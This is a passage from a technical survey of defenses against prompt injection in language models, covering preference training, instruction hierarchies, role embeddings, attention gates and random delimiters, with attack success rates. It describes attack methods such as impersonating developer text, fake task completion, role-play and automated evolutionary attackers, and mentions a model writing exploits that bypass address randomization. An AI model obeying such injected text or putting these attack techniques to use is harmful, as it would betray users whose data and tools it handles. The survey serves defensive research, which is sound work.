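StruQ shows a model only the right answers. A later method, SecAlign, also trains it against the wrong ones. Each training example consists of a prompt *x* with an injected instruction, a desirable reply *y*⁺ that answers the user, and an undesirable reply *y*⁻ that answers the injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give the objective, a standard one called direct preference optimization. If *p* is the model in training and *q* is a frozen copy from before training, it minimizes:

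loss = −log σ( β log [*p*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *q*(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *q*(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its original behavior. Before training, *p* and *q* are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the desirable reply and halves that of the undesirable one, the loss falls to about 0.22, with β set to 1 for simplicity.

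Training rewards the model for using any feature of the prompt that predicts which reply is desirable, because the formula does not refer specifically to the marker that separates instructions from data. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a user asked it to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply because the user's request was the last instruction in the prompt.

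The revised method, Meta-SecAlign, places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead. This change raised the model's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. The version with the shortcut had an attack success rate of 0% on the same benchmark, so anyone looking only at security would have preferred it.

Meta-SecAlign also takes its example replies from the model being trained. When the replies came from the more capable GPT-5 instead, attack success rose from 1.9% to 7.7% on AgentDojo and from 4.0% to 36.2% on another benchmark. Both versions used the same marker, so how well the model obeyed it depended on which model had written the example replies, a dependence that page tables don't have.

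### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from two levels to several. They compared language models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, the unrestricted processor state normally reserved for the operating system. To fix this, they ranked the sources of text, with the developer's system text first, then the user's messages, then tool results.

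A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the developer has told the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should speak Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request together. For hostile instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile, which is simpler than the general rule and closer to non-executable memory.

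Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt without training the model worked much less well. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed against the trained model, and suggested that future work build the hierarchy's levels into the model's embeddings.

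*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's successor, a training dataset. Its tasks are deliberately easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, so that a failure shows disobedience to the ranking rather than a lack of skill. A short program grades each answer. During training, an attacking model writes a message, tests it on the current version of the defended model, and revises it within a fixed budget. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

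The paper also states the ranking formally, as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and goes down the levels from the system text to the tool results. At each level, the procedure keeps only the replies that satisfy that level's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it skips those instructions.

Taken literally, this rule would not protect Bob's report. The user asks the assistant to send the report, and in the notes the attacker asks it to email a confidential file to someone else. The assistant can do both, so the two requests don't conflict unless the user or developer has forbidden the second email, and an assistant following the rule would send both. The rule only gives instructions in data the lowest priority, whereas code in a data page has no permission to run, even when it is harmless.

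The trained model did better in tests than the rule alone would suggest. GPT-5-Mini resisted 44% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal set of agent injections before the training and all of them afterwards. That set was static, so the researchers also hired 127 people and paid them bounties for breaking the models on the PIN-style tasks. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. The training also slightly reduced how often graders preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

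Guo and colleagues then froze the defender and trained an attacking model against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually throughout training. The answer-checking copy slowed this rise.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The strongest evidence against trained defenses comes from an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses tested. The defenses relied on special prompts, training, filters, or detectors that use a secret. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. Some attacks used full access to the model's internals, while others used only its output. The attacks included an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the changes, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

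The filter PIGuard held up somewhat better than most, with an attack success rate of 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers tested each defense on the benchmarks its designers had used, so the scores can't be used to rank the defenses.

Both trained defenses against prompt injection failed. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's static attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. In every case tested against StruQ, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning wrote text that, when placed at the start of the data, made the StruQ-trained model print a fixed word.

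Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures also failed against new manipulations. Searching for the worst manipulation at each step of training gave some protection, but only against the kinds of manipulation included in the search. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train on attacks prepared in advance. *IH-Challenge*, which appeared five months after the study, follows this advice by searching for new attacks during training, although its attacker's rising success rate shows that weaknesses remain.

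### Why impersonating the system text works

Most of the successful attacks on the trained defenses impersonated system text. In the published example against StruQ, the attacker's text describes the assistant's role, sets rules for answering, and explains that other software requires a certain word at the start of every answer. It reads like something a developer would write. It contains no reserved markers, so StruQ's filter deletes nothing.

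The model then has two conflicting clues about the same text. The marker identifies it as data, while the wording suggests that it comes from the developer. A processor ignores the wording, but a language model has learned to use both clues. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much of today's training data consists of conversations divided into roles, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system text says. Models therefore learn to give such text more influence even when nobody intends it. The privileged tag and the authoritative wording usually appear together in those conversations, so training does little to teach a model which of the two matters. Ye and colleagues' probes relied more on a message's style than on its tag, which suggests that wording often has more influence.

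The defensive training probably did little to correct this. StruQ's injected instructions were ordinary requests from a general collection, sometimes with fake markers in front. They taught the model to ignore a stray request for a recipe, but none of them posed as a developer's policy. Adding examples that do would help with this disguise, and *IH-Challenge* reports better resistance to fake system messages that its training had not included, but an attacker can then look for another disguise.

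This failure is more serious than the one that return-oriented programming exposed. In a code-reuse attack like that one, the processor never runs the attacker's bytes. StruQ's model followed an instruction that the attacker had written in the section marked as data, as if a processor had run code from a non-executable page. Filtering and reserved tokens meet the first part of the premise, because they prevent the attacker from forging the mark. Training does not meet the second part, because the trained model does not always obey the mark. Models trained to ignore instructions in data are therefore not a real counterpart of non-executable memory, although the software that prepares their prompts matches the first part.

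Marking text correctly also depends partly on the application, because the developer's software has to put each piece of text in the right section. If it put an attacker's text in the wrong one, that text would carry a genuine mark of authority. *When Context Gets Root* argues that training a model to respect the marks makes matters worse in that case.

### How much training lowers the risk

A defense can be useful without being a real counterpart, because few attackers have the resources that Nasr and colleagues assumed, and a model that resists most attempts is safer than one that resists none. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several trained models against TAP and an evolutionary search, using a small attacking model with 4 billion parameters and up to about 250 attempts per task. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the evolutionary search hijacked 70% of 40 AgentDojo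 tasks without a defense, 30% after an earlier form of defensive training, and 5% after the training developed in the paper.

The gains were smaller on a small Llama model, where Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of the same search only from 17.5% to 12.5%, or from seven tasks to five. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, was the easiest to hijack of the models tested this way, with the search succeeding on 92.5% of tasks. These tasks were harder to defend than usual because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already broken an undefended model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

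The largest commercial models now have much lower rates. The table shows results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from late 2025 to July 2026. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.8. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several developers.

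| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% per attempt, 2.09% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

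The first row comes from a different benchmark, so it does not show the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Other developers' models did worse on that older benchmark, with attack success rates as high as 92%. The general test allows a more informative comparison, with the attack success rate falling by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for another model, Mythos 5, reported the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

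The most striking result is for browser agents. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8 was 31% before safeguards, in a test where professional attackers worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. The figure fell to zero one version later, which is a large practical gain. But that result is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may have contributed as well as training. A developer who builds an agent on the model alone may not get the same protection.

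Anthropic published these results about its own models, though Gray Swan supplied some of the attacks. Outside tests also exist, but they are not entirely independent of the developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and their team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from the British and American governments' AI institutes.

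Even a 2% success rate for injections matters for an assistant that reads mail from strangers, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people. Anyone designing a system around a trained model has to assume that some injections will succeed. With non-executable memory, the processor runs none of the code on data pages, so programmers can rely on that boundary when designing the rest of the system.

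### More attacks or more kinds of attack

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a case in which training a model on more attacks did not protect it better. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against the Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection, using two methods, and attacked the trained copies in three new ways. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks.

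| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama, imitation of correct answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, imitation of correct answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but each rate comes from only 40 tasks. The first row compares 19 hijacked tasks with 11, while the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The experiment also compares trained agents only with each other, so it does not show that training made any agent easier to hijack.

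He and colleagues attribute the gap to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test the explanation, they had a language model describe how each injection worked, then measured how well the techniques found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this coverage stopped improving early, while the collections of attacks kept growing.

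They then built a tool that earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. It collected even more injections than PISmith, 8,299 on the Qwen model, and agents trained on them had the lowest rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%. A large collection evidently does help if it contains many techniques. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many techniques those attacks used.

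The complete method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to reason before each action. The agent must identify any instruction in the latest tool result and check that its next tool call serves a goal the user set. With this addition, the evolutionary search succeeded on 2.5% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model, and the Qwen agent completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than before training. The search used no knowledge of how PIPETTE works, so an attacker who targeted the reasoning step might succeed more often.

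The rule the agent learns is closer to what Bob's user needs than a ban on all instructions in data. A tool result may supply information for the user's goal but may not add a new goal, so the rule should block the command to email a confidential file. It should not block the false address, because the user asked for the report to be sent to the address in the notes.

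## Separate embeddings for instructions and data

StruQ's reserved markers show a model where the data begins, but each word of an email after the marker has the same input embedding as it would in a user's command. Several research groups have tried to mark every token instead. This would be closer to a processor's permission bit, which covers every byte of a memory page.

### Embeddings and role vectors

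A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored in a table with one entry per token. The model's layers then update these vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, which training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a second, much smaller table with one vector for each of four roles: system text, user text, data and the model's own output. If *E*(*x*) is the ordinary embedding of token *x*, and *s*ᵣ is the vector for role *r*, the model starts from

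*E*(*x*) + *s*ᵣ

The software around the model supplies the role, and training sets the role vectors along with the model's other weights. Wu and colleagues argued that delimiters mark only a few tokens, so their influence probably fades over a long document.

Wu and colleagues tested role vectors on Llama 2 13B with StruQ's handwritten attacks. After training on ordinary tasks, four of these attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average with delimiters alone and 33.7% with role vectors added. When the training also included attacks, delimiters alone stopped 99% of injections at the end of the data. Role vectors still helped against injections in positions not covered in training, reducing the success rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. But role vectors without special delimiters made almost no difference after ordinary training, so they recommend using both.

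### ASIDE's quarter turn

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees before the first layer. An instruction token keeps its embedding *E*(*x*), while the same token in data becomes *R* · *E*(*x*). The rotation *R* splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "send" at (3, 1) and "report" at (2, 2). In data, "send" becomes (−1, 3) and "report" becomes (−2, 2). The two versions of "send" are at right angles, because their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. But the dot product of "send" and "report" is 8 in both cases, so the relation between the two words is unchanged. The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about how words relate, without learning a second table. With only two numbers, another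 token's ordinary embedding might happen to be (−1, 3), but this is very unlikely with thousands.

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to learn, though the model still needs training to work with rotated text. Of the eight angles tested on one model, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

### The separation score and the injection tests

Zverev and colleagues started with six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters each. They trained three versions of each model: an ordinary one with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data, one with role vectors, and one with ASIDE. The training set had about 51,800 ordinary tasks and no attacks, so any difference in resistance to prompt injection came from the architecture.

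The main measure was the separation score from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, computed on 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. If a model answered 6,000 of the added requests when they were in the instruction, and also answered 1,200 of those 6,000 when they were in the data, it would score 80%.

ASIDE raised each model's score above that of the ordinary version, by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Role vectors gave no consistent improvement. On Qwen 3 8B, for example, the ordinary version scored 45.3%, role vectors 34.7% and ASIDE 71.4%.

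The Mistral result is harder to interpret because the ASIDE version answered only 25.3% of the requests in the instruction, against 45.0% for the ordinary version, so its score rests on far fewer requests. Zverev and colleagues think the drop reflects a brittle measure, since a separate test of answer quality showed no loss. On that test, the ASIDE and ordinary versions differed by less than three points for all six models.

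The table gives average attack success rates for the six models on indirect injection tests. BIPIA is a benchmark with instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code.

| Test | Ordinary version | Role vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

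These are good results for training that included no attacks, but the attacks tested were all static, and the gains vary widely between models. In the last row, nearly all of ASIDE's gain comes from Qwen 3, where the rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, and Mistral, where it fell from 24.3% to 10.8%. The other four models still followed the injection about half the time.

### A readable mark that the model can disregard

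Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the mark persists through the model's layers. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify each token as instruction or data, using prompts in which half of the data sections contained instructions, so that wording alone would not distinguish the two. With ASIDE, the probes were 100% accurate from the start and remained more accurate in later layers than with the other versions. With role vectors, they also started at 100% but fell to about the level of the ordinary version.

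A second analysis looked for an internal pattern that normally indicates an instruction. When requests were placed in the data, this pattern was active on 39% of their tokens in the ordinary model and 15% in the ASIDE model. The researchers then restored the unrotated embeddings of the injected tokens in an ASIDE model, changing nothing else. The model carried out the injected request almost twice as often, so the rotation provides some of the protection.

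ASIDE removes the overlap between starting vectors that Pant and colleagues used in the first step of their proof. But the attacks in the table still worked, even though the model had a perfectly readable record of where each token came from. The later layers have to learn how to use that record, just as they do with a delimiter.

### Stronger attacks on role marks

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a mark supplied only at the input loses its effect as it passes through the network. Their method, AIR, adds a role vector at every layer, using a separate table of vectors for each layer. This takes about 400,000 extra parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.005% of the total. Attacks that used the model's gradients had success rates 1.6 to 9.2 times lower against AIR than against delimiters and input-only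 role vectors.

Wu and colleagues tested their role vectors against an automated attack in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised the injection. Role vectors reduced the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% for a model trained on ordinary conversations, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% for a model also trained on attacks.

A later comparison suggests that models with role vectors still rely heavily on wording. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes InstruCoT, a training method that teaches a model to list the instructions in its prompt and check each one against the system text. The paper uses role vectors as a baseline and averages the results over four small models. The table shows the share of attacks each defense stopped when the attacker wanted to divert the model from its task.

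| Defense | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Role vectors | 60.5% | 72.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.0% | 85.9% |
| InstruCoT | 91.5% | 93.4% |

Role vectors stopped only 21.4% of indirect injections that used TopicAttack, which leads gradually from the topic of the surrounding text to the injected instruction. A gradual change of topic does not alter any token's role, so it would have made no difference if the role vectors had determined which instructions the model followed. Chang and colleagues did not test ASIDE.

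### ASIDE and tool use

ASIDE's original tests used single questions and answers, whereas an agent has to read a tool result and then call another tool. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. They trained eight versions with different data and methods and chose the best. Three of ASIDE's authors took part in the study, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results.

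The undefended model completed 63.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while the chosen ASIDE version completed 9 of 95 (9.5%). The ASIDE version got no tool output on 79 tasks. In one case, it wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list but ended its reply without calling a tool. Its attack success rate was 0%, but that is little evidence that the defense works, because the model could barely use tools.

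The rotation seems to be responsible, at least in this model. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the model completed 64.2% of the tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it, using the same training data. That data consisted of single exchanges, so training on longer conversations with tool calls might restore the lost performance.

### Reducing attention to data

Shilov and colleagues proposed a different place for the mark. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which decide separately how much each position draws on the others. A head gives every token a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to exp(score). Heads of Security multiplies this by a gate σ(*g*) between 0 and 1:

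attention to token *j* ∝ exp(score of *j*) × σ(*g*)

The number *g* depends on the head and on the roles of the two tokens. Suppose a head scores the user's request and a command in the notes equally, so each gets 50% of its attention. With a gate of 1 for the user's text and 0.1 for the notes, the shares become 91% and 9%. Training changes only these gates, which total 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B.

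The gates made adaptive attacks much less successful. RL-Hammer, which trains a model to write injections, succeeded in up to 97% of cases against the undefended model, 85% against one with Meta-SecAlign's training, and 10% against Heads of Security. When the protected model reasoned less before acting, the highest rate rose to 36%. An attack designed to defeat the gates, with full access to the model, still succeeded in half of the test cases. It needed about three times as much computation as it did against the other two models.

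Learning a separate gate for each head is important because some heads need the data to do the user's task. Shilov and colleagues also tried one fixed gate for all heads, with no training. The table shows the results as they reduced the weight of untrusted text relative to everything else. Utility is the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| Relative weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
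|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (undefended) | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| 24% | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 9% | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |

A moderate reduction helped with both goals, since fewer attacks interrupted the user's tasks. Larger reductions stopped nearly all attacks but made the agent nearly useless, especially on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. The learned gates did better on AgentDojo, with 59.6% utility and 1.1% attack success. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, they reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 33.7% to 18.3%.

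### What a hard rule would have to forbid

Role vectors, ASIDE and learned gates are not real counterparts of non-executable memory, which requires a mark that attackers can't change and that is always enforced. In all three, the software assigns the mark separately from the text, so nothing an attacker writes in the notes can change it. But the mark is not always enforced, because attention still carries information from the data to the position where the model chooses its next action, and only training determines how that information affects the choice.

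A gate fixed at exactly zero would be a hard rule. Pant and colleagues list such masks among the designs their theorem does not cover, along with "typed" attention, which restricts which kinds of token can influence others. A mask would have to block every route from the notes to the choice of action to guarantee that the notes cannot affect it, including indirect routes where a later token could read the notes and pass the information on. But if no trusted position may read the notes, the assistant cannot find Bob's address.

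A narrower mask could hide the notes while the model chooses a tool and reveal them while it fills in the recipient. The model could then choose to send an email because the user asked for one, and take only the address from the notes. But any text the model wrote after reading the notes would also have to count as data. Otherwise, the model could copy a command from the notes into its reasoning and later read it as trusted text. Heads of Security treats everything the model writes as trusted, so it doesn't prevent this.

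The narrower mask would also rule out tasks in which the agent should choose its action based on what it reads, such as accepting a meeting only if it starts after noon. It would still let the report go to the false address.

### Who assigns the mark

Like StruQ, all these designs rely on the developer's software to label each piece of text correctly. This is simple for an email program that labels the user's request as an instruction and every fetched message as data. It is harder when the user pastes a stranger's email into the request, because software that labels whole messages will mark the email as the user's own words. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of such a mistake by giving data the user's role vector. Even in a model trained to resist attacks, this raised the success rate of a simple injection from 13% to 23%.

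A tool result can also mix text from several sources. A web page may contain the site owner's buttons and menus next to comments that anyone could have posted. For a benchmark of web agents, Shilov and colleagues marked user-written content as untrusted and the fixed parts of the interface as trusted. Labeling text this way requires software designed around how each page is put together, which is realistic for a few familiar sites but not for the whole web. Bob's notes are even harder to label because colleagues and the attacker can edit the same paragraph.

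Marking the whole result as data is safer, but it rules out tasks such as installing a software package, where the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions. Shilov and colleagues leave the choice of trusted sources to other parts of the system.

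## Address randomization and random prompt delimiters

Address randomization relies on secrecy, because it hides memory addresses that an attacker needs. Several defenses for language models copy this idea by placing a string that the attacker cannot predict before and after untrusted data. Page permissions, reserved markers and rotated embeddings instead mark data in a way that the attacker cannot change, so they would work equally well if the attacker knew everything about the mark.

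### Hiding the addresses

An attacker who overwrites a return address has to supply a real address. Programs once had the same memory layout on every machine, so an attacker could look up the location of a library function on their own copy and use it everywhere. With address space layout randomization (ASLR), the operating system shifts a program's memory areas by random amounts each time it starts.

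PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, introduced address randomization in 2001. On 32-bit Intel machines, it moved the program's code, the shared libraries and the stack separately. It randomized 16 bits of the libraries' address, which gave 65,536 possible positions. It did not randomize the other 16 bits, because 12 of them give a position within a page and changing the top four would have made it hard to fit large blocks into memory.

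Address randomization relies on the attack needing an address that the attacker doesn't know, and on wrong guesses failing. They usually send the processor to unused memory or unrelated bytes, and the program crashes.

### Guessing and leaking an address

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long it would take to defeat 16 bits of address randomization. They added a buffer overflow, modeled on a real one, to an Apache web server protected by PaX randomization and non-executable memory. They then repeatedly overwrote the return address with guesses for the location of usleep, a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process and closed the connection immediately, while a right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because functions in a library stay at fixed distances from each other,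 they could then calculate the location of system, the function that return-to-libc attacks call.

The crashes did little to slow the attack, because Apache replaced each crashed process with a new one that had the same layout. The attacker could try the positions in order, which takes 32,768 guesses on average. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds. The trials used a fast local network and a server that accepted 150 connections at once, but a search 100 times slower would still have taken about six hours.

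Changing the layout after every crash would not have helped much. With 2ⁿ possible positions, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses on average to search a fixed layout in order, and only twice as many if the layout keeps changing. Adding random bits is far more effective. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, which would take about 115 years on average to search at the speed of their attack.

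More bits don't protect against leaks, however. If a second bug reveals one address in a memory area, the attacker can calculate where everything else in that area is. Frequent re-randomization helps because a leaked address soon goes out of date.

Language models can now do much of this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's model had written exploits that bypassed address randomization in operating system kernels. The model also produced 181 working exploits for known bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, where an earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,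 2026) added that the model could combine partial steps into a full attack, which is often necessary to get past address randomization. A defense that only makes an attack more laborious protects less when a model can do the labor overnight. Guessing 40 random bits remains impractical, but finding a leak has become easier.

### Random-sequence enclosure

Delimiters that anyone can type let an attacker forge the end of the data, as in the completion attacks that StruQ's filter blocks. Random-sequence enclosure prevents this by generating a new string for every request, placing it before and after the untrusted text, and naming it in the instructions. The attacker has to write the injected text before the string exists, so they can't copy it.

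Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, acknowledged that random delimiters would make this forgery hard, then demonstrated an attack they would not stop because it uses no delimiter. The injected text made it look as if the model had already finished its summary, then added a new instruction, which the model followed.

### Spotlighting

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed three defenses that make untrusted text look different from instructions. They tested these at Microsoft on 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo summarizing the documents. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 50% to 60% of cases.

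| Mode | Change to the untrusted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Symbols mark the beginning and end | About half the undefended rate |
| Marking | A symbol replaces every space | 3.1% |
| Encoding | The software converts the text to base64 | 0.0% |

Marking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tasks. Encoding severely reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often decoded the text wrongly, though GPT-4 mostly handled the encoded text. Microsoft has since added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields, its product for blocking prompt injection.

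Hines and colleagues assume that an attacker has read the system text, so they advise against fixed delimiters. For marking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1/*N*ᵏ chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters chosen from a set of *N*. With five characters chosen from the 32 punctuation marks on a standard keyboard, the chance is about one in 34 million. They also suggest putting the markers at random positions, because an attack written without spaces would otherwise contain no markers.

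For encoding, they warn against ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. An attacker could write gibberish that the cipher turns into a readable command. Base64 makes this much harder, although anyone can decode it.

### What altered text does to the model

Encoding was Spotlighting's most effective mode even though it uses no secret, so the method's results cannot depend mainly on secrecy. Hines and colleagues recommend random markers but report no separate success rates for them. They also say they do not clearly understand why the method works.

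Google's researchers tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it probably works mainly by disrupting how the model's software splits the attacker's trigger phrases into tokens. The model can still summarize the email but is less likely to respond to a command that reaches it in unfamiliar fragments.

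Fixed delimiters can help too. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for agents that run commands on a computer. On a set of tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defense, averaged over five models. Enclosing each piece of outside text in fixed labels that named its type reduced this to 25.7%, and plain instructions to ignore injected commands reduced it to 14.3%. Neither defense used randomness, so if a random delimiter lowers the attack success rate, a fixed one might have done so too.

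### The guessing formula

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, from June 2025, depends more explicitly on secrecy. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* that an attacker must guess a prompt's structure to break out of it. Their software keeps a list of separator pairs, each with an opening and a closing string. For every request, it picks a pair at random, puts the user's text between the two strings, and tells the model to ignore any instructions there.

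Suppose the attacker knows the whole list of *n* pairs and includes one guess in the attack. The guess is right with probability 1/*n*, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attack then always succeeds. If the guess is wrong, the attack still succeeds with probability *p*. The total chance of success is

*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

With 100 pairs and *p* = 5%, this gives 1% + 4.95% = 5.95%. The formula can also be written as

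*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*

which shows that a longer list can reduce only the second term. However many separators there are, *P* never falls below *p*. The paper gives a second example with 1,000 pairs and *p* = 1%, which changes both numbers at once. Changing them separately shows how much each contributes:

| Separator pairs (*n*) | Success after a wrong guess (*p*) | Total success (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
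| 100 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.10% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90.01% |

In an attack that needs a memory address, *p* is close to zero, because a jump to the wrong address almost never does what the attacker wants. With PaX's 65,536 positions, *P* is about 0.0015%, and each additional random bit halves it. In a prompt, *p* is the success rate of an attack that doesn't require knowing the separator. Willison's attack was of this kind, and an attacker can keep rewriting one to make it more persuasive.

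### What determines the success of a wrong guess

Wang and colleagues tried to lower *p* by testing many separators and having a language model produce variations of the best ones. Long ASCII strings with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while separators made of emoji never brought *p* below 10%. Emoji strings are no easier to guess than strings of punctuation marks, so this difference comes from how the model interprets the separator.

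The wording of the system text mattered even more. The researchers compared five ways of explaining the separators to GPT-3.5, using the same list of separators each time, so the separators were equally secret. The attack success rate was 21% when the system text said that the user's input was between the separators and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The rate was 95% when the system text called the same space a "valid input zone" and warned against external commands.

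With the best separators and wording, 1,200 fixed attacks of 12 types succeeded an average of 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Role-playing attacks, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions, succeeded 33.4% of the time on Llama. The average therefore understates the risk from an attacker who notices this and uses only role-playing. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

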